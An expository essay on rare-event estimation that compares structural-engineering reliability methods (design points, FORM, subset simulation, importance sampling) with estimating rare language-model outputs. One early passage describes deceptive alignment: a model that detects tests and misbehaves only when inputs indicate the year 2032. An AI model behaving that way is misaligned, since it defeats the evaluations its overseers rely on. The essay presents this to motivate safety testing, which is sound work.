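# Continuous limit-state benchmarks and rare language model outputs: where the comparison holds and where it fails

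## What do the two rare-event problems have in common?

Rare-event estimation deals with probabilities too small to find by counting. Structural engineers use it to estimate how likely a bridge or a tall building is to fail in an earthquake, and machine learning researchers have recently begun to use it to estimate how often a language model produces a very rare output. Engineers can test a new method on textbook problems whose failure probability they already know. Because the two tasks have the same mathematical form, success on those problems seems at first to be evidence that the method will also work on language models.

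### The engineering problem

Take a tall building in an earthquake. How far it sways depends on quantities that nobody knows exactly, such as the strength of its steel and the motion of the ground from moment to moment. Engineers treat these quantities as a random vector X with a probability density f. They then write down a limit-state function g, a function of the inputs that is zero or negative exactly when the building fails. If the largest tolerable sway is 30 centimetres, for example, g can be 30 minus the sway. Moustapha, Marelli and Sudret (2021), in *Active learning for structural reliability*, define the failure probability as

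P(g(X) ≤ 0) = ∫ f(x) dx, taken over all x with g(x) ≤ 0.

In real cases, no one has a formula for g. To find g(x) for a single x, an engineer has to run a finite-element model, which simulates the structure by dividing it into many small pieces, and one run can take a long time. Testing a grid of inputs is impractical because n steps along each of d input axes require nᵈ runs, and d is often around 1,000 when the engineer divides the ground motion into time steps (Zuev, 2015, *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation*). The failure probabilities in this literature range from about 10⁻² to 10⁻⁹.

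### The language model problem

A language model reads and writes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Given a sequence, the model computes a series of vectors of numbers, called activations, layer by layer. It uses the last vector to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A chatbot usually picks its next token at random, favoring tokens with high logits. A simpler rule is to always pick the token with the highest logit, so that the same input always gives the same output.

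Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, posed the problem with this simpler rule. They choose a distribution D over input sequences and a target token t, and they want

P(M(x) = t), with x drawn from D,

where M(x) is the highest-scoring token for the input x. Their models have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, and the last activation is a vector of 512 numbers. D draws every token of the input independently, for instance from English words according to their frequency. The target can be any token; Hilton (2025), in the talk *Low probability estimation*, used "tree" as the example. Nobody minds if a model writes "tree", of course. The token stands in for something worse, and it has the advantage that no one can dispute whether the event occurred. Wu and Hilton concede that the stand-in is unrealistic, since a simple filter could block any single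 token, and the outputs that worry people are long.

In this version, only the input is random. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) instead holds the prompt fixed and studies the randomness of the model's output.

### Why such small probabilities matter

One thing the two problems have in common is scale. ChatGPT reportedly receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day, and *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier et al., 2026) notes that a behaviour with probability 10⁻⁶ could then occur thousands of times daily. Models that look safe in a quick test can still have such behaviours. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) tested several safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of them when it answered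 each once, always choosing the highest-scoring next token. When the researchers sampled 10,000 random answers to each request, at least one answer was harmful for 74% of the requests.

The inputs also change, so a failure that is rare on the testers' inputs may be common on the users' inputs, especially if some users are looking for it. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording of a query can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

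An extreme case is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only while its inputs look like a test. Hilton describes a model that works out the current date from the documents it receives and misbehaves only if the year is 2032. Testers could forge newspapers from 2032, but they would probably get some detail wrong, and the model would recognise the test. They could instead randomise every detail they are unsure of, such as the name of the president, so that a tiny fraction of the forgeries would be convincing. The testers might never sample one of these, but a method that could estimate the small probability of failure would still reveal the problem.

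A listener at the talk objected that the failure probability under the testers' distribution may not predict much about failures under a different, hostile one. Hilton replied that adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that cause failures and train the model on them, has the same difficulty. That is fair, but whoever chooses D still has to include convincing forgeries, because without them the estimate will be reassuring but uninformative. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* suggests a sensible choice, which is to let D be the process that testers follow to produce their attacks on the system. The failure probability is then the chance that an attack succeeds, which is worth knowing even if none has succeeded so far. The estimate can also be rough. A model that deliberately does harm when it mistakes a test for real use would do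 so far more often than a model that could only do harm by accident, so an error of a factor of ten may not matter.

### Why counting fails

The obvious method is to draw N inputs, count the failures and divide by N. If the true probability is p, the variance of this estimate is p(1 − p)/N, and its relative standard error (the standard deviation divided by p) is

√((1 − p)/(Np)) ≈ 1/√(Np).

For an error of 10%, Np has to be 100, which means the analyst has to see about a hundred failures. That takes a million samples at p = 10⁻⁴, a hundred million at 10⁻⁶, and a hundred billion at 10⁻⁹.

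With far fewer samples, the estimate is usually 0 and otherwise much too high. Suppose p is 10⁻⁶ and the budget is 100,000 samples. About nine runs in ten will find no failures and return exactly 0. The rest will return at least 10⁻⁵, which is ten times the true value. Wu and Hilton observe that a result of 0 gives no way to tell a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

Beck and Zuev (2015) stress in *Rare Event Simulation* that the accuracy of plain sampling doesn't depend on the number of input dimensions or the shape of the failure region, which may be as irregular as a fractal. The error formula is therefore the same for token sequences as for Gaussian vectors. This is why both fields use plain sampling, with a very large number of samples, to check other methods. Any faster method has to use some knowledge of where the failures are.

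### Two ways to do better

Importance sampling changes the distribution from which the inputs come. Instead of the original distribution p(x), the analyst draws from another distribution q(x) under which failures are common, and corrects for the change by giving each failing input the weight p(x)/q(x). The identity behind it is

P(failure) = E_p[1{x fails}] = E_q[1{x fails} · p(x)/q(x)],

where 1{x fails} equals 1 for a failing input and 0 otherwise, and the subscript on E names the distribution over which to average. The identity holds for every q that can produce all the failing inputs that p can produce. Suppose the true probability is 10⁻⁶ and q makes each failing input 500,000 times as likely as before. Half of the draws then fail, each failure counts as 2 × 10⁻⁶, and a hundred draws give the 10% accuracy for which plain sampling needs a hundred million. The ideal q is the original distribution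 restricted to the failing inputs. A single draw from it would give the exact answer, but to write it down one would need to know that answer already. A poor q, on the other hand, can be worse than none. If it seldom visits some part of the failure region, the few draws from that part carry enormous weights, and most runs miss them and come out too low.

Splitting keeps the original distribution and approaches failure in steps. It needs a score s(x) that rises as an input gets closer to failing, and a ladder of levels L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K with failure at the top. An input that reaches one level has also reached all the lower ones, so

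P(s ≥ L_K) = P(s ≥ L₁) · P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) · … · P(s ≥ L_K | s ≥ L_{K−1}).

Zuev explains this with coins. Twenty heads in a row have a probability of about 10⁻⁶, but each further head, given the heads before it, has a probability of one half, which is easy to measure. The algorithm draws a batch of inputs, sets the first level so that the best tenth pass, and discards the rest. It then refills the batch by a random walk that starts from the inputs that passed, stays above the level and otherwise follows the original distribution. After about six rounds it reaches a probability of 10⁻⁶. Beck and Zuev calculate that at this probability subset simulation, the version most familiar to engineers, needs roughly 800 times fewer samples than plain sampling for the same error.

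Neither identity requires Gaussian inputs or a smooth g, and both hold for sums over token sequences as well as integrals. The hard part is finding a good q, or a good score and a random walk that explores effectively. Engineers rely on geometry for this. For example, they often centre q on the design point, the most likely failing input.

### What a known answer is for

A fast method can be wrong without any outward sign. Suppose the failure region has two separate parts of equal probability and an importance sampler only ever visits one of them. Every run will return about half the true failure probability, so the runs will agree with each other, and the error will show only when the estimate is compared with the true value.

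The simplest benchmark of this kind has a single input, a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and counts any value of 5 or more as a failure. Then g(x) = 5 − x, and a table of the normal distribution gives the failure probability as 2.87 × 10⁻⁷. A method that returns 10⁻⁹ here is wrong, but when the reference value is itself an estimate, the error might be in the method or the reference. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, see this as a weakness of earlier work on language models, in which some studies based their reference values on a handful of observed events and others had no independent reference for their rarest events. Engineers have more benchmarks with reliable reference values, and Moustapha and colleagues could run 39 methods on 20 shared test problems, 15 times each.

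### The logit margin as a limit-state function

The language model problem needs only a small change of notation to look like the engineering one. Write z_i(x) for the logit of token i, and define the logit margin of the target as

m_t(x) = z_t(x) − max z_i(x), where the maximum runs over all tokens i other than t.

If "tree" has a logit of 3 and the highest logit among the other tokens is 9, the margin m_t(x) is 3 − 9 = −6. The model outputs "tree" when the margin is positive. So g(x) = −m_t(x) is a limit-state function, because apart from exact ties, it is zero or negative exactly when the model outputs the target. g also provides the score that splitting needs, since it measures how far an input is from failing as well as whether it fails. Some events don't have such a natural score. Yang and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that deletes important data, which is naturally described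 as a yes or no.

*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) had already used splitting to estimate how often a small random disturbance of an image makes a classifier err. Its score was the highest logit of any wrong class minus the logit of the right one. So the method still works when a trained network replaces the building model. But the inputs in that work were pixels, real numbers that a random walk can change by arbitrarily small amounts.

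For a language model the failure probability is a sum,

P(g(x) ≤ 0) = Σ p(x), taken over all token sequences x with g(x) ≤ 0,

and p(x) is the probability of the sequence x under D. The sum is finite, but nobody can carry it out: GPT-2 Small, an early model from OpenAI, has 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary, and Yang and colleagues count about 10⁴⁷ sequences of only ten tokens. Nor is there any such thing as a slightly different token. A random walk must replace one token with another outright, and the margin may jump when it does. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, avoid the tokens by stating the same event as a condition on the final activation, which is a vector of real numbers, although its distribution is not one that anybody chose or can write down. The form of the problem is thus the same in both fields. What remains to be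 settled is how much of the engineers' success came from that form, and how much from inputs that were Gaussian and could move by small steps.

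## What do smooth limit states and Gaussian inputs make possible?

With Gaussian inputs and a smooth g, an engineer can often estimate a probability of one in a million from a few dozen runs of the model. The engineer finds the most likely way for the structure to fail and measures how far it is from the average case. This method relies on particular properties of the Gaussian distribution and of g, and if one of them is missing, the estimate can be wrong by a factor of 100, even with only two inputs.

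### Standard normal space

Strength, load and ground motion come in different units and follow different distributions. Engineers first convert them into independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1, the coordinates of standard normal space. An input x that is already Gaussian, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, becomes u = (x − μ)/σ. An independent input with some other continuous distribution function F becomes

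u = Φ⁻¹(F(x)),

where Φ is the distribution function of the standard normal. The 99th percentile of x turns into the 99th percentile of the Gaussian, which is 2.33. The recipe needs inputs with a natural order, which tokens lack.

Zuev names two standard tools that engineers use when the inputs depend on each other. The Rosenblatt transformation converts the inputs one at a time, using the distribution of each input given the earlier ones. The Nataf transformation needs only the distribution of each input and the correlations between them. Vořechovský (2022) points out in *Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling* that this may be too little information, because many joint distributions can share the same correlations, and the Nataf transformation may not be able to produce any of them.

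Converting the inputs to Gaussians moves any awkwardness in their distribution into g, so it doesn't make a hard problem easy. *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation* (Breitung, 2017) gives an example with two inputs. Both look Gaussian near the average, but above 3.5 the second has a much heavier tail. Failure requires the first input to reach about 5.9 in either direction, the second to reach about 7.2, or some combination of the two. The first threshold is closer before the conversion, but 7.2 on the second input converts to about 4.6, so most failures come from the second input. In Breitung's run, subset simulation still went towards the first input, because nothing near the average showed that the second input's tail was different.

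For a case where everything goes well, take a steel rod that carries a load. Its strength is Gaussian with a mean of 300 kilonewtons and a standard deviation of 30, and the load is Gaussian with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 40. The rod fails when the load reaches its strength, so in standard normal space

g(u) = (300 + 30u₁) − (100 + 40u₂) = 200 + 30u₁ − 40u₂.

### Finding the design point

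The density of n independent standard normal variables is

(2π)^(−n/2) · exp(−|u|²/2),

which depends only on |u|, the distance from the origin. The most likely failing point is therefore the nearest one, and the engineer can find it by minimising |u| subject to g(u) = 0. This is the design point, and its distance from the origin is the reliability index β. It may not be the most likely failing point in the original units, Vořechovský remarks, because the conversion stretches some regions more than others.

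The usual search method is due to Hasofer and Lind, with an extension by Rackwitz and Fiessler. At the current point u, it replaces g by its linear approximation and jumps to the point nearest the origin where that approximation is zero:

u_new = [∇g(u)·u − g(u)] · ∇g(u) / |∇g(u)|².

Here ∇g is the gradient, the vector of slopes of g along each input. For the rod, the search starts at the origin, where g is 200 and the gradient is (30, −40), with a squared length of 2,500. The first step goes to −0.08 · (30, −40) = (−2.4, 3.2). Because g is linear, this step completes the search, and β is √(2.4² + 3.2²) = 4. In physical units, this point represents a rod with a strength of 228 kilonewtons under a load of 228 kilonewtons. The engineer also learns how failure is likely to happen, with the load 3.2 standard deviations above its mean and the strength only 2.4 below.

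With a curved g, the search takes several steps and may end at the wrong point. Vořechovský tested a function of Breitung's with four local design points, at distances of 4.26, 5.13, 5.26 and 5.90 from the origin. A high peak of g lies between the origin and the nearest point, so the search enters a valley and ends at the third. The estimate from that point is 7.3 × 10⁻⁸, about 150 times smaller than the true probability of 1.13 × 10⁻⁵. The same calculation from the nearest point gives 1.01 × 10⁻⁵.

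### From one point to a probability

*Reliability analysis of high-dimensional models using low-rank tensor approximations* (Konakli and Sudret, 2016) describes the first-order reliability method, which replaces the failure boundary with the plane that touches it at the design point and counts everything beyond that plane as failure. Since rotation doesn't change the Gaussian density, the axes can be rotated so that the design point lies on the first axis. Failure then means u₁ ≥ β, whatever the other inputs are, and its probability is Φ(−β). For β = 4 this is 3.17 × 10⁻⁵. The answer is exact for the rod, whose strength minus load is Gaussian with a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 50. Because β and Φ(−β) determine each other, engineers often quote β instead of a probability, and they can also compare estimates by their β values.

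Real boundaries are curved, but the method still works for many of them because the Gaussian density falls quickly. If the design point is at distance 4, the density one unit further out is exp(−(25 − 16)/2), or 1.1%, of its value at the design point. Along the tangent plane it falls more slowly, to 61% after one unit and 1.1% after three. With only a few inputs, nearly all of the failure probability therefore comes from a small patch around the design point, and the shape of the boundary elsewhere hardly matters. A second failure region at distance 5 would add less than 1% to the failure probability.

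The second-order method also accounts for the curvature of the boundary at the design point. With two inputs, it divides Φ(−β) by √(1 + βκ), where κ is the curvature, counted as positive if the boundary bends away from the origin. With more inputs, there is one such factor for each direction along the boundary. Breitung works out the case g(u) = β²/2 − u₁u₂, a textbook example for subset simulation. The boundary is a hyperbola with two branches, each with a design point at distance β and a curvature of 1/β there. Each branch therefore contributes Φ(−β)/√2, and the two together give √2 · Φ(−β).

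For β = 4, failure means that u₁u₂ is at least 8. A single tangent plane gives 3.17 × 10⁻⁵, two planes give 6.33 × 10⁻⁵, and the second-order method gives 4.48 × 10⁻⁵. The exact probability comes from integrating the density of a product of two Gaussians, and it is 4.42 × 10⁻⁵. (Breitung's formula for the exact answer leaves out the integration and gives a value about 5% too high here, although the difference vanishes for large β.)

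Neither method shows how large its error is. An engineer who wants an error estimate can instead use importance sampling, drawing inputs from a Gaussian centred at the design point u*. Each failing input then has weight exp(β²/2 − u*·u). For the rod, half of the draws fail, and about 450 draws give an error of 10%, while plain sampling would need about three million. The weights also correct for a curved boundary. But Moustapha and colleagues call the presence of several design points a major shortcoming of this approach, since the sampler may miss whole failure regions.

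Even a unique design point can be misleading. In Vořechovský's example g(x) = 3 − x₁⁴/33 − x₂, the nearest failing point to the origin is (0, 3). The boundary has zero curvature there, so the second-order correction is zero. But the boundary bends towards the origin on both sides, and near x₁ = ±2.84 it is only 3.02 units from the origin. These two regions contribute a large share of the failures, but they can't be detected from the behaviour of g near the design point.

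### When the values of g lead the wrong way

The failure probability depends only on the sign of g, so many different functions can describe the same failures. *Failure Probability Estimation and Detection of Failure Surfaces via Adaptive Sequential Decomposition* (Gerasimov and Vořechovský, 2023) illustrates this. The design point also depends only on the boundary, which Breitung says was an important reason engineers adopted β. Subset simulation, however, ranks safe inputs by their values of g, so it may give different answers for two functions with the same boundary.

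Breitung constructed an example of this. A system has two independent components, one of which fails if u₁ > 5 and the other if u₂ < −4. The second failure is about a hundred times as likely, so the true probability is about Φ(−4) = 3.17 × 10⁻⁵. With g(u) = min(5 − u₁, 4 + u₂), subset simulation finds this value. Breitung then replaced 4 + u₂ by a logistic function,

1/(1 + exp(−2(u₂ + 4))) − 0.5,

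which is also zero at u₂ = −4. The boundary is the same as before, but Breitung reports that the samples now moved towards the point (5, 0), and the estimate was Φ(−5) = 2.87 × 10⁻⁷.

The formula as printed can't produce this result. The logistic term never exceeds 0.5, while 5 − u₁ is larger than that for practically every sample, so the ranking would follow u₂ and lead the algorithm to the correct region. Making the logistic term larger, for instance 20 times as large, would mislead the algorithm without changing the boundary. Near the origin this term is almost flat, so the samples with the lowest g are those with a high u₁. The algorithm has usually discarded every sample moving toward u₂ = −4 before any gets close enough for the logistic term to start falling.

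Kanjilal and Bect (2026), in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, tested another of Breitung's examples much more heavily, running subset simulation 10,000 times with 500 samples per level. Failure means u₁ ≥ 4 or u₂ ≥ 5, and the true probability is about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, nearly all of it from the first condition. As u₁ grows, g falls slowly up to 3.5 and then steeply. As u₂ grows, g falls steeply up to 2 and then slowly. The early levels therefore favour samples with a high u₂, which lead to the rarer failure. The estimates averaged 3.23 × 10⁻⁵, almost exactly right, but a typical single run was wrong by a factor of nearly 80. Most runs lose the main failure region and come out far too low, so a minority must come out far too high to balance them. An engineer whose model is slow may only have time for one run, and it would probably be one of the low ones. Even with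 4,000 samples per level, the typical error was a factor of 5.

Kanjilal and Bect propose dividing the space into wedges that start at the origin and giving each wedge its own levels, so that samples survive in several directions. When two wedges separated the two failure regions, the typical error at 500 samples per level fell to a factor of about 3. Splitting the space into left and right halves instead brought no improvement, because the half with the main failure region also contained part of the other. The remedy therefore depends on knowing roughly where the failures are.

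Losing a failure region doesn't always make the estimate wrong. Breitung also ran subset simulation 50 times on a symmetric function with four equally distant design points. Nine runs found all four points, 29 found three, 11 found two and one found a single point. Breitung warns that this might lead to estimates that are too low. Here it doesn't, because symmetry makes the chance of passing from one level to the next the same in all four regions, so samples from any one of them give the right product. However, a run that misses regions still gives a wrong description of how the system fails.

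Breitung concludes that engineers should use subset simulation only if they can check the result by another method. This is a strict rule, since Breitung also accepts that enough samples would give the right answer in all these examples. But the output of a failed run doesn't show that more samples are needed.

### Why the design point means less in high dimensions

The squared length of a standard normal vector with n components is a sum of n squares, each with a mean of 1, so the vector's length is usually close to √n. With 1,000 inputs, nearly all samples lie in a shell between 29 and 34 units from the origin. A design point at distance 4 is much closer to the origin, in a region where samples almost never fall. The density is far higher there than in the shell, but the shell has so much more volume that it holds almost all the probability.

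For a flat boundary this makes no difference, and Φ(−4) is still exact. A typical failing input has a u₁ slightly above 4 and ordinary values for the other 999 inputs, which puts it about 32 units from the design point. Over such a distance even a very slight curvature matters. Suppose that failure requires

u₁ ≥ 4 + 0.001 · (u₂² + u₃² + … + u₁₀₀₀²).

The design point is still (4, 0, …, 0), and the boundary looks straight when plotted against any single other input. But the sum in brackets is nearly always close to 999, so failure requires a u₁ of about 5. The true probability is about 3 × 10⁻⁷, and the first-order estimate of 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ is about 100 times the true value. The simple second-order formula gives about 6 × 10⁻⁷, which is much closer but still twice the true value.

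*Geometric insight into the challenges of solving high-dimensional reliability problems* (Katafygiotis and Zuev, 2008) uses this kind of geometry to question the significance of the design point in strongly nonlinear problems. It also concludes that a fixed importance sampling density is practically impossible to choose for general nonlinear problems with many inputs. The weights are sensitive to even small changes in the density. If an analyst draws a single input with a standard deviation of 1.1 instead of 1, the effective sample size falls by about 1.5%. With 1,000 such inputs the losses compound, and four million draws are worth about as much as one draw from the original distribution.

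Subset simulation doesn't need such a density, but its random walk has a related problem. The standard Metropolis–Hastings algorithm proposes new values for all inputs together. In 1,000 dimensions, a step of any useful size almost always leads to a point of much lower density, so the algorithm rejects it and stays where it is. The modified version that engineers use accepts or rejects each input's new value separately, then checks whether the combined point is still above the current level. Katafygiotis and Zuev explain geometrically why this overcomes the problem. The modification requires independent inputs, but they don't have to be Gaussian.

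How much this matters in practice varies by problem. Valdebenito, Pradlwarter and Schuëller (2010), in *The role of the design point for calculating failure probabilities*, found that approximate methods may be unsuitable for nonlinear problems with many inputs. They recommend advanced simulation, though even that may not be applicable in some extreme cases. By contrast, *Implications of high-dimensional geometry for structural reliability analysis* finds that the first-order method may work well in many high-dimensional engineering problems. However, the method gives no indication of its own accuracy. In the example above, nothing in the first-order calculation would distinguish the curved boundary from a flat one.

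### When g has only a few values

Some engineering models return only "safe" or "failed", and others return one of a few states. A simulation may also crash for certain inputs and return nothing. With a yes-or-no g, the gradient is zero wherever it exists, so the search for a design point can't move. Subset simulation can't start either, because the samples in its first batch usually all have the same value, so it can't pick out the best tenth to keep. Vořechovský tested several methods on a wavy, roughly circular boundary with seven equally distant design points and a failure probability of 2.58 × 10⁻³. When g returned numbers, subset simulation located all seven regions, given a few thousand samples per level. When g returned only the sign, subset simulation, directional sampling and the search for a design point all failed completely. Plain sampling and importance sampling from a wider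 Gaussian centred at the origin still worked, but inefficiently.

A g with a few distinct values causes subtler errors. *An adaptive subset simulation algorithm for system reliability analysis* (Chan, Papaioannou and Straub) studies networks such as those that supply power or water, where g often changes in jumps. Suppose that 2% of the samples have a g of 1, another 30% have a g of 2, and the rest have higher values. The tenth percentile is then 2. If the algorithm keeps every sample with a g of 2 or less, it keeps 32% of them, but the standard formula records a conditional probability of 10%. This makes the estimate too low by a factor of 3.2, and the same error can occur again at the next level. The paper proposes an adaptive algorithm for such problems. Another remedy is to define a continuous score, for instance from random walks through the network, although this takes a lot of computation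 when the network is large.

Even a g with a full range of values may be a poor guide to failure. In a test problem called the black swan, an input fails if x₁ > 2 and x₂ > 5, which has probability Φ(−2)Φ(−5), or about 6.5 × 10⁻⁹. Its g is 5 − x₁ when x₁ ≤ 2 and 5 − x₂ otherwise. Subset simulation therefore pushes x₁ up towards 2 but doesn't push x₂ towards 5. To bring g below 3, a single step must then take x₁ past 2 and end with x₂ above 2, which the random walk may never do.

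Vořechovský's own method needs only the sign of g. It assumes that an untested input behaves like the nearest tested one, and it picks each new test to classify as much probability as possible as safe or failing. On the wavy circle it gave an accurate estimate after about 70 evaluations. It doesn't need g to be smooth, but it needs the failing inputs to lie together in large regions. On a function with one large failure region and twenty small, scattered ones, it missed more than half of the small ones and estimated a failure probability of 0.034 instead of 0.073. A later method by Gerasimov and Vořechovský divides the space into triangles, or their equivalents in higher dimensions, with tested inputs at the corners. It also needs only the sign of g, but it works best with at most eight input variables.

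### Which method needs which assumption

The methods have quite different requirements. In the table, an informative score is a g that decreases as safe inputs get closer to the important failures.

| Method | Smooth g | Gaussian inputs | Few design points | Informative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | no | no | no | no |
| First-order method | yes, with a nearly flat boundary | yes | yes | yes, to find the design point |
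| Second-order method | yes, including its curvature | yes | yes | yes, to find the design point |
| Importance sampling at the design point | only to find the point | to define the point, but not for the weights | yes, or one density for each | yes, to find the design point |
| Subset simulation | no | no, but it needs a random walk that keeps to the input distribution | not strictly, though it may lose some regions | yes, throughout |
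| Nearest-neighbour classification | no | for its choice of test points | no, if the failure regions are large | no |

Only the first- and second-order methods need the Gaussian distribution to compute the probability, because the formula Φ(−β) comes from that distribution. But every method in the table except plain sampling needs a useful measure of closeness to failure. This measure can come from the value of g or from the distance between inputs, but the black swan and the scattered failure regions show that either can fail to provide one, even when inputs are continuous.

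## Why does the design point have no counterpart among token sequences?

The design point depends on the link between distance and probability in Gaussian inputs. Token sequences have no such link, and the obvious ways of creating one don't work. Engineers have still estimated very small probabilities for systems whose inputs are all discrete, so the lack of a design point doesn't make the problem hopeless.

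### Distance between token sequences

A vocabulary of V tokens gives Vᵏ sequences of length k. The tokens have no natural order. The software that splits text into tokens numbers them, but the numbers are only labels, and token 501 may be unrelated to token 500. The simplest distance between two sequences is the number of positions in which they differ, a whole number from 0 to k.

This distance is very coarse. A sequence of 26 tokens from Wu and Hilton's vocabulary has about 1.25 million neighbours at distance 1, and replacing "tree" with "bush" adds as much distance as replacing it with a bracket. Most pairs of sequences are also about as far apart as possible. If 1,000 tokens are equally likely, two random sequences of 20 tokens differ in every position 98% of the time.

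Token sequences also have no origin, a centre from which probability falls with distance. If tokens are independent and equally likely, all sequences of k tokens are equally likely too. If some tokens are more common than others, the most likely sequence is the most common token repeated k times. But the number of tokens changed from that sequence doesn't determine another sequence's probability, which also depends on which tokens replace them.

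### Giving each token an interval

An engineer's first thought might be to convert the tokens to Gaussian variables anyway. List the tokens in some order and give each one an interval of a standard normal variable u, with the same probability as the token. For 1,000 equally likely tokens, token number j gets all values of u for which

(j − 1)/1000 < Φ(u) ≤ j/1000.

Drawing u from a Gaussian and looking up its interval then produces every token with the right probability. Suppose that the input is a single token, and that exactly one of the 1,000 tokens causes failure. The failure probability is 0.001, but the first-order estimate, Φ(−β), depends on where the failing token is in the list:

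| Place in the list | Failing values of u | β | First-order estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | below −3.09 | 3.09 | 0.001 |
| 10th | −2.37 to −2.33 | 2.33 | 0.01 |
| 100th | −1.287 to −1.282 | 1.28 | 0.1 |
| 500th | −0.0025 to 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The method counts everything beyond the design point as failure, including every token earlier in the list. Its estimate is correct only if the failing token is first or last. With a random order, the estimate averages about 0.25, which is 250 times the true value.

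Putting the failing tokens first would solve the problem, but anyone who knows which tokens fail can add up their probabilities instead. With longer inputs, there may be no suitable order. Suppose the model fails whenever the last two tokens are the same. In the plane of the two Gaussian variables, the failing region is then 1,000 rectangles, one for each token. Reordering the tokens moves the rectangles, but each row and column still contains exactly one, so no order lets a straight line separate them from the rest of the plane.

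The first-order method formally requires a smooth, one-to-one map with a smooth inverse (a diffeomorphism), according to the *FORM* page of the manual for the OpenTURNS software library. The interval map is a step function. Each u gives one token, but every u in an interval gives the same token, so the inverse is not uniquely defined, as Chan and colleagues note in their work on subset simulation.

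Sampling methods can still use the map from u to tokens, because it is all they need. Chan and colleagues tested this on a single input with seven possible values and a failure probability of 10⁻⁵. Because of tied values of g, standard subset simulation gave estimates that were 98% too low on average, while their adaptive version was only 3.5% too high. But the seven values were numbers and g increased with them, so a small step in u led to a state with a similar g. When tokens are in an arbitrary order, a small step leads to an unrelated token, so the walk is no better than drawing a new token at random. *Bayesian improved cross entropy method for network reliability assessment* (Chan, Papaioannou and Straub, 2022) reports that even on engineering networks, a standard way of learning an importance sampling distribution often fails to converge when the map is used to make the inputs continuous.

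Ordinary text is more complicated because its tokens depend on each other. The Rosenblatt transformation can handle this dependence in principle, since a language model provides the conditional probabilities it needs. Dorman and colleagues write the probability of a text as the product of these conditional probabilities. But if a small step in the first Gaussian variable changes the first token, it also changes the intervals for all later positions, so the rest of the text may change even though the other Gaussian variables have stayed the same.

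With continuous inputs, arbitrary choices of this kind usually change the estimate less. The Rosenblatt transformation can take dependent inputs in any order, and *Application of the Rosenblatt transformation in First-Order System Reliability approximations* (Meinen and Steenbergen, 2025) measured how much the order matters. For one common non-Gaussian type of dependence, changing the order changed most of the first-order estimates by 10% to 30%. In the vocabulary example, the order of the tokens can change the estimate by a factor of 500.

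### The most probable failing sequence

Perhaps the most probable failing sequence can take the place of the design point, without any geometry. This sometimes works for discrete systems. In *Bayesian improved cross entropy method with categorical mixture models*, Chan, Papaioannou and Straub (2023) illustrate their method with a network of five components. The network fails if component 3 fails, if components 1 and 2 both fail, or if components 4 and 5 both fail. The three most likely failing states account for 92% of the total failure probability of 2.80 × 10⁻³, so a list of those three is a good summary. A single state would be a poor one, because each accounts for less than a third of the total.

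For token sequences, even a long list may be useless. Take inputs of 20 independent tokens, and a set S of tokens with a total probability of 0.05. The model fails if at least 10 of the 20 positions hold a token from S. The failure probability is a sum of binomial terms,

P = Σ C(20, m) · 0.05ᵐ · 0.95²⁰⁻ᵐ, for m from 10 to 20,

which is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸. Around 95% of it comes from inputs with exactly ten such tokens. There are C(20, 10) = 184,756 ways to choose their positions, all equally likely, and each contributes about one part in 194,000 of the total. Starting from one pattern, moving a single token of S to another position gives 100 further patterns. All 101 together contain only about 0.05% of the failure probability, so a sampler that stays close to one failing pattern will miss nearly everything.

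Each pattern also covers a huge number of sequences. Suppose the most common token in S has a probability of 0.01 and the most common token outside S has a probability of 0.05. The most probable failing sequences then contain ten copies of each, in any order. Together, the 184,756 possible arrangements have a probability of about 2 × 10⁻²⁸, a negligible part of the total failure probability of 10⁻⁸. Nearly all failing inputs mix common and less common tokens, and each of these inputs is much less likely than any one of the repetitive sequences. The design point has a similar weakness in 1,000 dimensions, where almost no samples fall near it.

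A comparable Gaussian event would have a design point. If failure means that the sum of 20 independent Gaussian variables exceeds some limit, the design point has all 20 variables equal and moderately high. A token is either in S or outside it, so the nearest equivalent is a distribution over sequences in which every position has an even chance of holding a token from S.

That distribution works very well for importance sampling. Raise the probability of S from 0.05 to 0.5 in every position, without changing the relative frequencies inside and outside S. About 59% of the draws then fail. A draw with m tokens from S has the weight

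(0.05/0.5)ᵐ · (0.95/0.5)²⁰⁻ᵐ,

which is 6.1 × 10⁻⁸ for m = 10. About 420 draws give an error of 10%, while plain sampling would need nearly nine billion. The event is discrete and has no design point, yet it is easy to estimate once one knows which tokens matter.

### How engineers handle discrete inputs

Engineers have methods for learning such a distribution. The cross-entropy method, for example, searches a family of distributions, such as all those with independent inputs, for the member closest to the distribution of failing inputs. With independent discrete inputs, the closest member gives each value in each position the same probability it has there among the failing inputs. In the ten-of-twenty example, this would give S a probability of 0.502 in each position.

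At the start, there are no failing inputs to count. *Cross-entropy optimisation of importance sampling parameters for statistical model checking* (2012), which deals with systems that jump between discrete states, starts from a distribution that already produces at least a few rare events. It also keeps the number of parameters small by taking them from the description of the system rather than from its much larger set of states. The improved cross-entropy method, which Chan and colleagues use, can start from the original distribution. In each round it gives every sample the weight Φ(−g/σ), in addition to the usual correction for how the sample was drawn. Safe samples still count, but those with a low g count for more. The method then fits a new distribution to the weighted samples, draws the next batch from it and reduces σ, so the weight gradually shifts to the inputs that fail.

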